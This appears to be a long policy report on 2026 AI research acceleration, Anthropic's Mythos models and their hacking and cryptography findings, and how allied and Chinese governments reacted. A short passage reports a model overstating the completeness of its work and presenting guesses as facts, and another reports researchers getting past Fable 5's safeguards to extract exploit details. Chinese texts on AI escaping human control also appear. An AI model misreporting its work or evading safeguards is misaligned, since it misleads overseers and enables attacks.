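Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, its own plans include better security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and an outside review of its risk report. The company argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The British officer who wanted a railway to Seistan because Russia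 might build one made a similar argument.

### What the tests have found

Most tests of AI research give a model a clear goal and an automatic score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that such tests leave out much of what researchers do. It describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both pieces of research. The sample of two papers is small, though the graders knew the questions unusually well.

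Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and kept trying things that were not working. METR tested the model before its release and found it especially strong where feedback was plentiful and success was easy to measure, but below expert level on the tasks that required the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up human researchers.

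AI systems' research judgement also appears to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with what the human had done. It preferred the answer from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and that from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. But the test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human did badly. In 127 other cases where the human's next move had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

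None of these tests measures how much AI is speeding up a whole company. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thought the effect on overall progress was less than twofold, and METR suspects that the researchers' estimates were too high. The research group Epoch AI proposes a different measure in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It divides the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Later ratings could show whether the automated share is growing. The ratings are judgements, and Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt.

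Heavy use of AI does not necessarily speed up research. In September Anthropic said that AI was a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress, but that it saw no clear sign of dramatic acceleration. If research is getting harder, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its usual pace.

On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic based on months of unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent more.

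METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had said nine weeks earlier. Both draw on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic saw a single jump in April, with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old rate of improvement, while METR saw a faster rate since the previous October. These patterns are hard to distinguish in the data. In September the index stood at 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1, but the uncertainty range for Mythos 5.1 alone ran from 158.2 to 169.0, which includes the other two estimates. Anthropic also warned that its indicators lag, so it would have had trouble detecting a very recent change. By November its view was closer to METR's, at least about the future.

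### What a foreign government could observe

Public models are the easiest evidence to obtain, because foreign researchers with access can run their own tests on them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company can also use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than the best model Anthropic then offered. Since a research model does its work inside the company, a rival would most want to test this kind of internal system.

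Company statements are plentiful and spread quickly. Within a day of Anthropic's June essay, Long Yue, a writer for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, had reported its figures for code and productivity, and some critics' suspicion that the company was talking about danger to hold back its competitors. A foreign analyst might take a prospectus more seriously than an essay, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. But a prospectus can still be wrong in either direction, because lawyers like to disclose every conceivable risk and a company selling shares has reason to suggest that its technology is about to advance rapidly.

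Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so satellite images and electricity records can give a fair idea of how much computing capacity a company has. They show much less about how the company is using it, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of research agents. A company could move much of its capacity from customers to research without altering the building. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, which is also a problem for any plan to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

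Hiring is just as ambiguous. A lab might stop recruiting junior researchers because AI has taken over their work or because money is short. Another might keep recruiting because AI has made each researcher more valuable.

The most useful figures are secret. Anthropic removed many of its leading indicators of research acceleration from the public version of its August report because they were sensitive, and METR's November study also contains redactions. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied partly on a source that METR said it could not disclose. Spies might obtain some of this information, but a government without such spies has to decide how far to trust a rival country's companies and the evaluators those companies chose to give access.

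### A calm reading and an alarmed one

An analyst in a foreign ministry could use this evidence to write a reassuring report in December 2026. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents failed at original research. Google lists neither of its thresholds as reached for Gemini 4 Argon. Only one company has declared that it has met its threshold, and it based that declaration on a forecast. Even if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month lead would grow to 18 months after a year, assuming the rival did not speed up at all. That would put the rival at a serious disadvantage, but a much smaller one than in the tenfold case. The rival would have time to respond, and the lead would not by itself threaten a country with survivable nuclear weapons.

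The same material could support an alarming report. In May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. By August, the company had an internal model that appeared stronger than anything it offered, and the public could not test it. At the top of METR's range, the six-month lead would grow to two and a half years after twelve months, assuming the acceleration does not increase further. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

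The calm reading fits the measurements better. They are consistent with a moderate acceleration at one company. The alarmed reading depends mainly on that acceleration compounding, and nothing published shows that it will. But a government deciding whether it is in danger also has to judge how wrong the calm reading could be, and the public evidence is a poor basis for that judgment. In ten weeks, Anthropic went from seeing no sustained doubling to declaring its threshold met. An analyst who had relied on its September statement would have had to explain the change to a minister in November without access to the figures behind it.

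## Claude Mythos Preview and the responses of other governments, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, most of them large American technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

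Hacking ability is useful to a state at once, while automated research might make it stronger later. Spies already use software flaws to steal secrets, and armed forces can use them to disable machinery. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-backed attacks. It had briefed American officials beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, received access. Most other governments had to judge the model from what Anthropic chose to publish.

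### How big the jump was

Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that examines advanced models, published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

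Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models roughly equal, partly because the testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic's partners received completed a simulation involving industrial control systems in three of ten attempts.

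The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and spending that much on the search would uncover more flaws anyway. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work. It thought the main advantages of Mythos Preview were probably fewer false alarms and more accurate ranking of which flaws mattered, which would still save people a lot of time.

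Whoever holds a seven-month lead could do real damage by using it to attack. But the lead is a "wasting asset," Trachtenberg's phrase for the American nuclear lead, because every repair removes a target. A repair to Linux or a web browser also protects users in China if they install it. Glasswing would do much less to help protect software that Chinese companies make for Chinese customers.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 passes risky requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model, though Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions never triggered this. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but not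 the cybersecurity abilities that had worried governments. In October Anthropic was still vetting security professionals who wanted access to those abilities.

### Breaking codes

In July, AI also began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Governments depend on cryptography even more than on any particular program. A software company can repair a flaw within days, but if the encryption protecting diplomatic messages is broken, a rival can read all the messages it recorded in earlier years.

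Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

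In October an Anthropic model traced some unexplained numbers, which the NSA had supplied for American standards adopted in 2000, to an ordinary random number generator. Some people had long suspected that the numbers concealed a backdoor, but this now looks much less likely. In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated form of a widely used cryptographic system.

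OpenAI and Anthropic also told the American government about weaknesses they did not publish. According to a summary on the news site Digg, The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, on the grounds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

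A foreign government could interpret the NSA's request as an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading or as an attempt to use that knowledge itself. The request fits either motive because the agency's job includes both protecting codes and breaking them. No official foreign reaction to the request, the joint statement, or the HAWK and RSA findings has been documented so far. Intelligence services that took the news seriously would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

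### Allies asking for access

American allies' documented reactions to Mythos were mostly about access. Britain started with far more of it than the rest of Europe. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Britain was running its own tests while European authorities could see almost nothing of the model. In April Politico contacted eight cybersecurity agencies on the continent, and according to Gizmodo's *European cyber agencies feel left out of Anthropic's spooky AI party*, the Dutch agency replied that it was hard to verify the effect of the flaws without technical details.

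Japan's government was alarmed within weeks, long before it could try the model. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the central bank governor and the heads of the three largest banks. Afterwards she described "a threat that is already upon us" and announced a working group that she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She could not say exactly what an attack with such a model would do, but she assumed it would cause long disruptions. Her alarm had come partly from other officials. She mentioned discussions at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund, and said central bank governors were also discussing the subject among themselves. Finance officials meet often and share a fear that a loss of confidence will spread from bank to bank, so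 an American company's warning spread quickly among them.

In May, Japanese opposition leader Takahiro Anno complained that his government had responded more slowly than Britain's. According to Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, he said Britain took about a week after the announcement to tell financial institutions to act, whereas Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did not issue instructions until the week he spoke. Takaichi called the search for flaws a race against time.

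Anthropic owned the model, but the US government had a large influence on who could use it. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations, including some in Japan, and that the White House objected. According to Newsquawk's summary of the report, *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, American officials worried about security and feared that extra users would leave too little computing power for their own government. Japan therefore negotiated with the US Treasury. In mid-May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Katayama that access would come in about two weeks. On 2 June, nearly three weeks later, she announced that Japan's government and some of its financial institutions had it, according to the Financial Services Agency. The same day, Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries,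 as reported in MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026).

The European Commission had more trouble getting access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came too late. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson then said the EU's new enforcement powers, which would begin in August, could secure access if necessary. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the EU its own model. In late May Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for Mythos, and a few days later Anthropic told them that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Some members of the European Parliament wanted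 much more. In Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, the Czech member Markéta Gregorová demands access "at any cost", and her Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis says that Europe has at most a few months to build its own systems.

The first documented requests from India for access to Mythos came from companies. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, which wanted to test their own systems. No comparable request from the Indian government is documented, but India attended the G7 summit in June as a guest, and an Indian AI founder was among the invited executives.

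### Eighteen days without access

On the evening of 12 June, three days after the public release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The reason was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing special, because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The US government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations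 regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, but foreign members of Glasswing waited longer.

Washington was worried about a failed safeguard and was not trying to punish its allies, but the allies saw how easily it could cut them off. Britain, which had been the best-placed foreign government in April, spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that the country's defence now depended on its AI capability. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic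 AI*).

The European Commission was particularly upset because it had been preparing to join an American alliance on chips and minerals. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Bertuzzi, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (*AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that his country could not rely on the goodwill of partners able to cut off the model.

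G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June and discussed exempting a few "trusted partners" from the ban. Three diplomatic sources described the idea to Rose, Rinke and Payne, who report that the partners might be countries or companies. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes its supporters' argument to Washington that sharing with friends would help keep China from catching up. This was probably the argument most likely to persuade the Trump administration. It also gave Beijing another reason to see the West as united against it, because governments whose immediate problem was an American ban were presenting the technology as a contest with China. In a milder joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects of advanced AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

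After the ban ended, the allies' plans for independence moved slowly. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity that, according to Bertuzzi, consisted mostly of recommendations and, according to The Record, has no legal force. Under its most important measure, the Commission and ENISA are to draft a blueprint for access to advanced models by the end of 2026. The Commission complained in the plan that companies outside Europe often decide who gets access without explaining their criteria. Britain had a £500 million fund for home-grown AI before the ban, so the fund is not evidence of a change of course, though the ban strengthened the case for it. ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer, according to Newman (2026).

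These governments feared that criminals or hostile states would get similar tools while their own banks and power companies lacked them, though none said that it feared an American attack. After 12 June they also feared dependence, much as Britain did after 1945, when it lost access to American atomic research and decided to build its own bomb. A leading AI model is probably harder than a bomb for a middle-sized country to reproduce, because the best models keep improving. A bomb design from 1952 still worked in 1960, but a model six months behind may miss flaws that a newer one can find.

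### China's fear of attack

China worried about access too, but its officials also thought that the United States might use the model against them. They had some reason for concern even before Mythos appeared, because early in 2026 there were reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about tools that would automatically search China's power grids and other utilities for weaknesses to exploit in a war. In March, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded by calling the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

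That spring a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic refused immediately, and the request caused alarm in the US National Security Council, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*, which relies on The New York Times. It isn't clear whether the representative was acting for the Chinese government. A country would want the model whether it planned attacks or feared them and wanted to find its own flaws first. The Americans could not tell which motive was behind the request, and China likewise could not tell whether the NSA had access to the model for attack or defense.

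The best evidence of official fear comes from unnamed sources. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as possible offensive weapons. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that the officials questioned why Anthropic denied China the system even for normal purposes, and that they were considering countermeasures. Beijing may have kept these concerns private because President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States on 24 September and it reportedly wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere beforehand. In public, Beijing instead called for international cooperation and broader access to AI in a white paper published in June, while the G7 was meeting without China, as The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* describes.

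Some Chinese commentary expressed commercial worries rather than fear of attack. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes a pessimistic article for company founders about the future of laboratories that publish less capable models. Such articles do not show what the government thought.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out earlier in the year because the company would not allow its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Those conditions could offer Beijing little reassurance, because a company's conditions are a weak guarantee against its own government. On 5 June a directive required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A week later Washington showed that it could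 cut off foreign users' access to a model in an evening.

Even so, there is no sign that Mythos brought China closer to using force. The measures Chinese officials were considering never became public in detail. Nothing published suggests Mythos threatened China's second-strike capability, and the model's lead over others was short enough that Chinese developers could expect to close it. There is also no documented official reaction from Russia, Iran or North Korea.

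### Calls for common rules

Governments soon began to doubt that they could contain the capability. At her April press conference, Katayama wondered whether limits on such models were possible, since future ones might be free to everyone. Chatham House expected restrictions to slow the models' spread at best, and argued that blocking a model just before its release does not slow the research behind it.

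The most ambitious official proposal came from Britain. On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to the magazine Business Quarter.

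The choice of the G20 matters because its members include China, Russia and India. In June the G7 had discussed how a few friends of the United States might get access to American models. The compact would instead ask rivals to accept the same rules. Its central aim is to keep AI under human control, which does not require any of them to accept American leadership. Disclosure and independent checks might also give foreign governments some of the evidence they lacked in April. How much they would learn depends on whether the rules cover models that companies use internally and never release, which the proposal does not yet settle. As far as is known, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly responded to the proposal by early December. Britain has no leading model of its own, so the companies with the most to disclose would be American and Chinese.

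## How China reads American AI progress, 2016 to 2026

Chinese officials had reason to fear that Mythos would help someone break into their country's power grid. But a government can fear a hacking tool without expecting its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and only that expectation would make a preventive attack tempting. There is little public evidence that Beijing expects the United States to gain such an advantage. Chinese officials and experts write a great deal about the dangers of AI, but they mostly worry that people might lose control of it, that it might cause disorder at home, or that the United States is using it to hold China back.

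Published writing is an imperfect guide to what China's leaders believe, because the Communist Party discusses national security mainly in private and its editors check what appears in its press. A warning from a serving minister, or in the Party's own theory journal, is therefore much stronger evidence of the leaders' views than the same warning on a commercial news site.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

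In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game from China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese world champion, Ke Jie, in the town of Wuzhen in China. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, Ke was "shocked" and thought no human player would have made some of AlphaGo's moves.

AlphaGo had no military use, but the Chinese military paid close attention. Patell and Guest cite a doctoral thesis by W. Xiao (2025) of Columbia University, which draws on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. To estimate the match's effect, Xiao compared the number of military publications on AI with a weighted mix of other series that had tracked it closely before AlphaGo appeared. Military publications on AI rose significantly relative to this mix afterwards, and Xiao calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for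 China. Xiao also found that the military researchers' writing treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

In 2016 it was a big assumption that AI progress at an American-owned company would strengthen the US government. DeepMind was based in London, and in 2018 its American owner, Google, decided not to renew a Pentagon AI contract after staff protested. The assumption looks more reasonable in 2026, when the NSA uses Anthropic's models and the US government can cut off their foreign users overnight.

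Xiao's result shows what military researchers were writing about, but not what the leadership feared. Researchers everywhere cite a rival's success when they want a bigger budget. A major reorganisation of the Chinese military in early 2016 may also explain part of the increase, although the texts themselves support Xiao's reading.

*The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, finds that American success in AI has become a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists. They mostly worry about falling behind, and their usual remedy is to copy the United States, which they also use as a benchmark.

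China's government published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after Ke's defeat, though its drafters must have started earlier. China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, notes that the plan's research goals included AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In October 2018 Xi Jinping gathered the Politburo to study AI, one of the first times the top leadership openly treated it as a means to national power.

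### How much Beijing wants AGI

If Chinese leaders expected AGI to decide the contest with the United States, they would probably put it at the centre of their policy. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines whether they have. It interprets what is happening in China in four ways and asks under each whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. No single interpretation is enough, and CNAS concludes that China's approach is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one.

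Chinese writing on AI shows a mixture of military and commercial concerns. In January 2025 the military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The article's translator explains that editors check the paper's contents against the Party line, but this was a forum piece on page 7 and shouldn't be read as doctrine. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar in Beijing, urges Chinese companies to use open models and low prices to win over third countries, where he expects much of the competition with America to take place.

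Some Party theorists deny that AI is anything to fear. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister publication of the Party's theory journal, printed an essay by Yang Jianlei as part of *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (2026). Yang insists that AI is a tool for production, neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He warns that popular misunderstandings, such as panic about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. A reader who accepted this would see an American lead in AI as an economic problem, like a lead in machine tools.

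Chinese perceptions of the gap with the United States have also changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, and Defense One (2025) reports that state media presented it as proof of Chinese leadership. By September 2026, Zhou Li was writing in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), an essay for a Beijing reading club, that the gap at the frontier kept narrowing. Zhou's examples include Kimi K3, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among 189 models, and GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws. The essay isn't a statement of policy, and its benchmarks are flattering to Chinese models, but someone who believes its argument has little reason to fear that China will be left behind for good.

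CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth or military force, at a cost that compared well with the alternatives, which gives Beijing a reason not to panic. The report's recommendations may be less reassuring to Chinese readers. One is that Washington rehearse when and how it might act to keep AGI out of Chinese hands.

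### The minister's essay

In early September 2026, several leaders of American AI companies said that the technology was becoming dangerous and that the industry should slow down. According to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the Chinese response was to dismiss this as "fearmongering". Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party's *People's Daily*, attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic. Global Times is often shriller than Chinese diplomats, so its articles are weak evidence of policy. But Beijing has reason to be suspicious, since a general slowdown would preserve the American lead. In this case, China's fear of America is that it will trick China into halting its own progress.

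Despite the dismissal, Chinese officials evidently took the danger of AI seriously, even as they distrusted the Americans who were warning about it. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces official concern back to a safety framework of September 2024. The framework's drafters, working under China's internet regulator, said they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi himself said that AI should always remain under human control.

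On 13 September Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a government outlet. It was the most authoritative statement on the subject that autumn apart from Xi's own speeches. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. Officials had expressed such fears only anonymously in August, but Chen stated them publicly, eleven days before Xi was due in the United States.

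According to Thorbecke, though, Chen's main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability. Cyberattacks came second, and he did not mention human extinction. His fear of disorder at home overlaps with his fear of America, because he expects foreigners to cause some of the disorder. But he fears subversion and sabotage, which a state can suffer for decades without losing its independence. A security minister would naturally emphasise the threats his ministry exists to fight, and the generals may rank them differently.

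### Washington changes the name

On 22 September President Trump announced that his administration would stop using the term "artificial intelligence" and call the technology "super intelligence". People who worry about a decisive advantage think superintelligence would confer one, so the announcement was a good test of whether China would show alarm. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to the new term. This is an official position, but it is so bland that it shows only that Beijing did not want a quarrel just after a summit.

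In *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"* (15 October 2026), Mei Yang, a commentator for the Chinese outlet Greater Bay Area Review, points out that today's models are still clearly short of superintelligence in the strict sense and that American officials know this. Mei thinks the new name is politically useful because it presents AI to a doubtful public as an opportunity and signals that Washington now regards AI as a national project.

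Mei was more impressed by the Super Intelligence Force, which the US government created on 4 October under the director of national intelligence, who reports on its work directly to the president. It brings together intelligence, trade controls and defence research, and Mei observes that it resembles the special task forces that Chinese leaders set up for their own priorities. Mei has no official standing to speak for Beijing, but the argument continues a line of thought that Xiao found in 2016. At that time, Chinese military researchers had to infer that an American company's abilities belonged to the American state, whereas ten years later Washington was building the connection in public. Mei's concern is plainly America, and Mei expects a long mixture of rivalry and cooperation.

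### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's theory journal

On 16 November, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival.

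Jacques Thibodeau collects reactions to the article in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It should be read cautiously, because the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Still, the editors stood by the passage, and *Qiushi*'s website repeated it word for word eleven days later in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

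In this passage, Qing Yuan treats AI itself as the danger and says that such risks cross borders. Elsewhere, the article includes America, without naming it, among "certain countries" that treat AI as a security matter, impose repeated export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan complains that this behaviour destroys the trust needed for cooperation on military AI. Qing Yuan never connects the two subjects by suggesting that one country might emerge from an intelligence explosion with permanent power over the rest. The omission is striking because Western writers on AI have worried about this for more than a decade, though an author who shared this worry might not be free to publish it.

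*Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), a companion piece drawn from the same article, proposes a modest remedy, which is to start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. A government that thought it had two years to avoid subjugation would probably not start with these subjects.

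Other writers close to the state took a similar line that month. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under China's industry ministry, argued in *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (2026) that an AGI nobody can govern would only increase the scale of the risk. Fang Binxing, an engineer famous for helping build China's internet censorship system, proposed four limits on AI, according to Guangming Online's *How to Draw Boundaries for AI Agents* (2026). One would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution. Both were discussing loss of control over the technology, and Fang's examples included OpenAI's runaway agents.

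American warnings helped to spread this fear. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had worked out how to control advanced AI. Within four days the Shanghai news site Guancha had retold it at length in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (2026). Although Guancha is a nationalist outlet, it presented the "alien minds" Pachocki described as a danger to everyone rather than as an American weapon.

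### Self-improving models in China

Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research too. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November TMTPost's *Have the Chinese Built the "Lithography Machine for Making AI"?* described an agent from ModelBest that rewrote some of DeepSeek's most important low-level code without human help, making it 9.8% faster. The improvement is real but narrow, and AI systems at American laboratories already make similar ones regularly.

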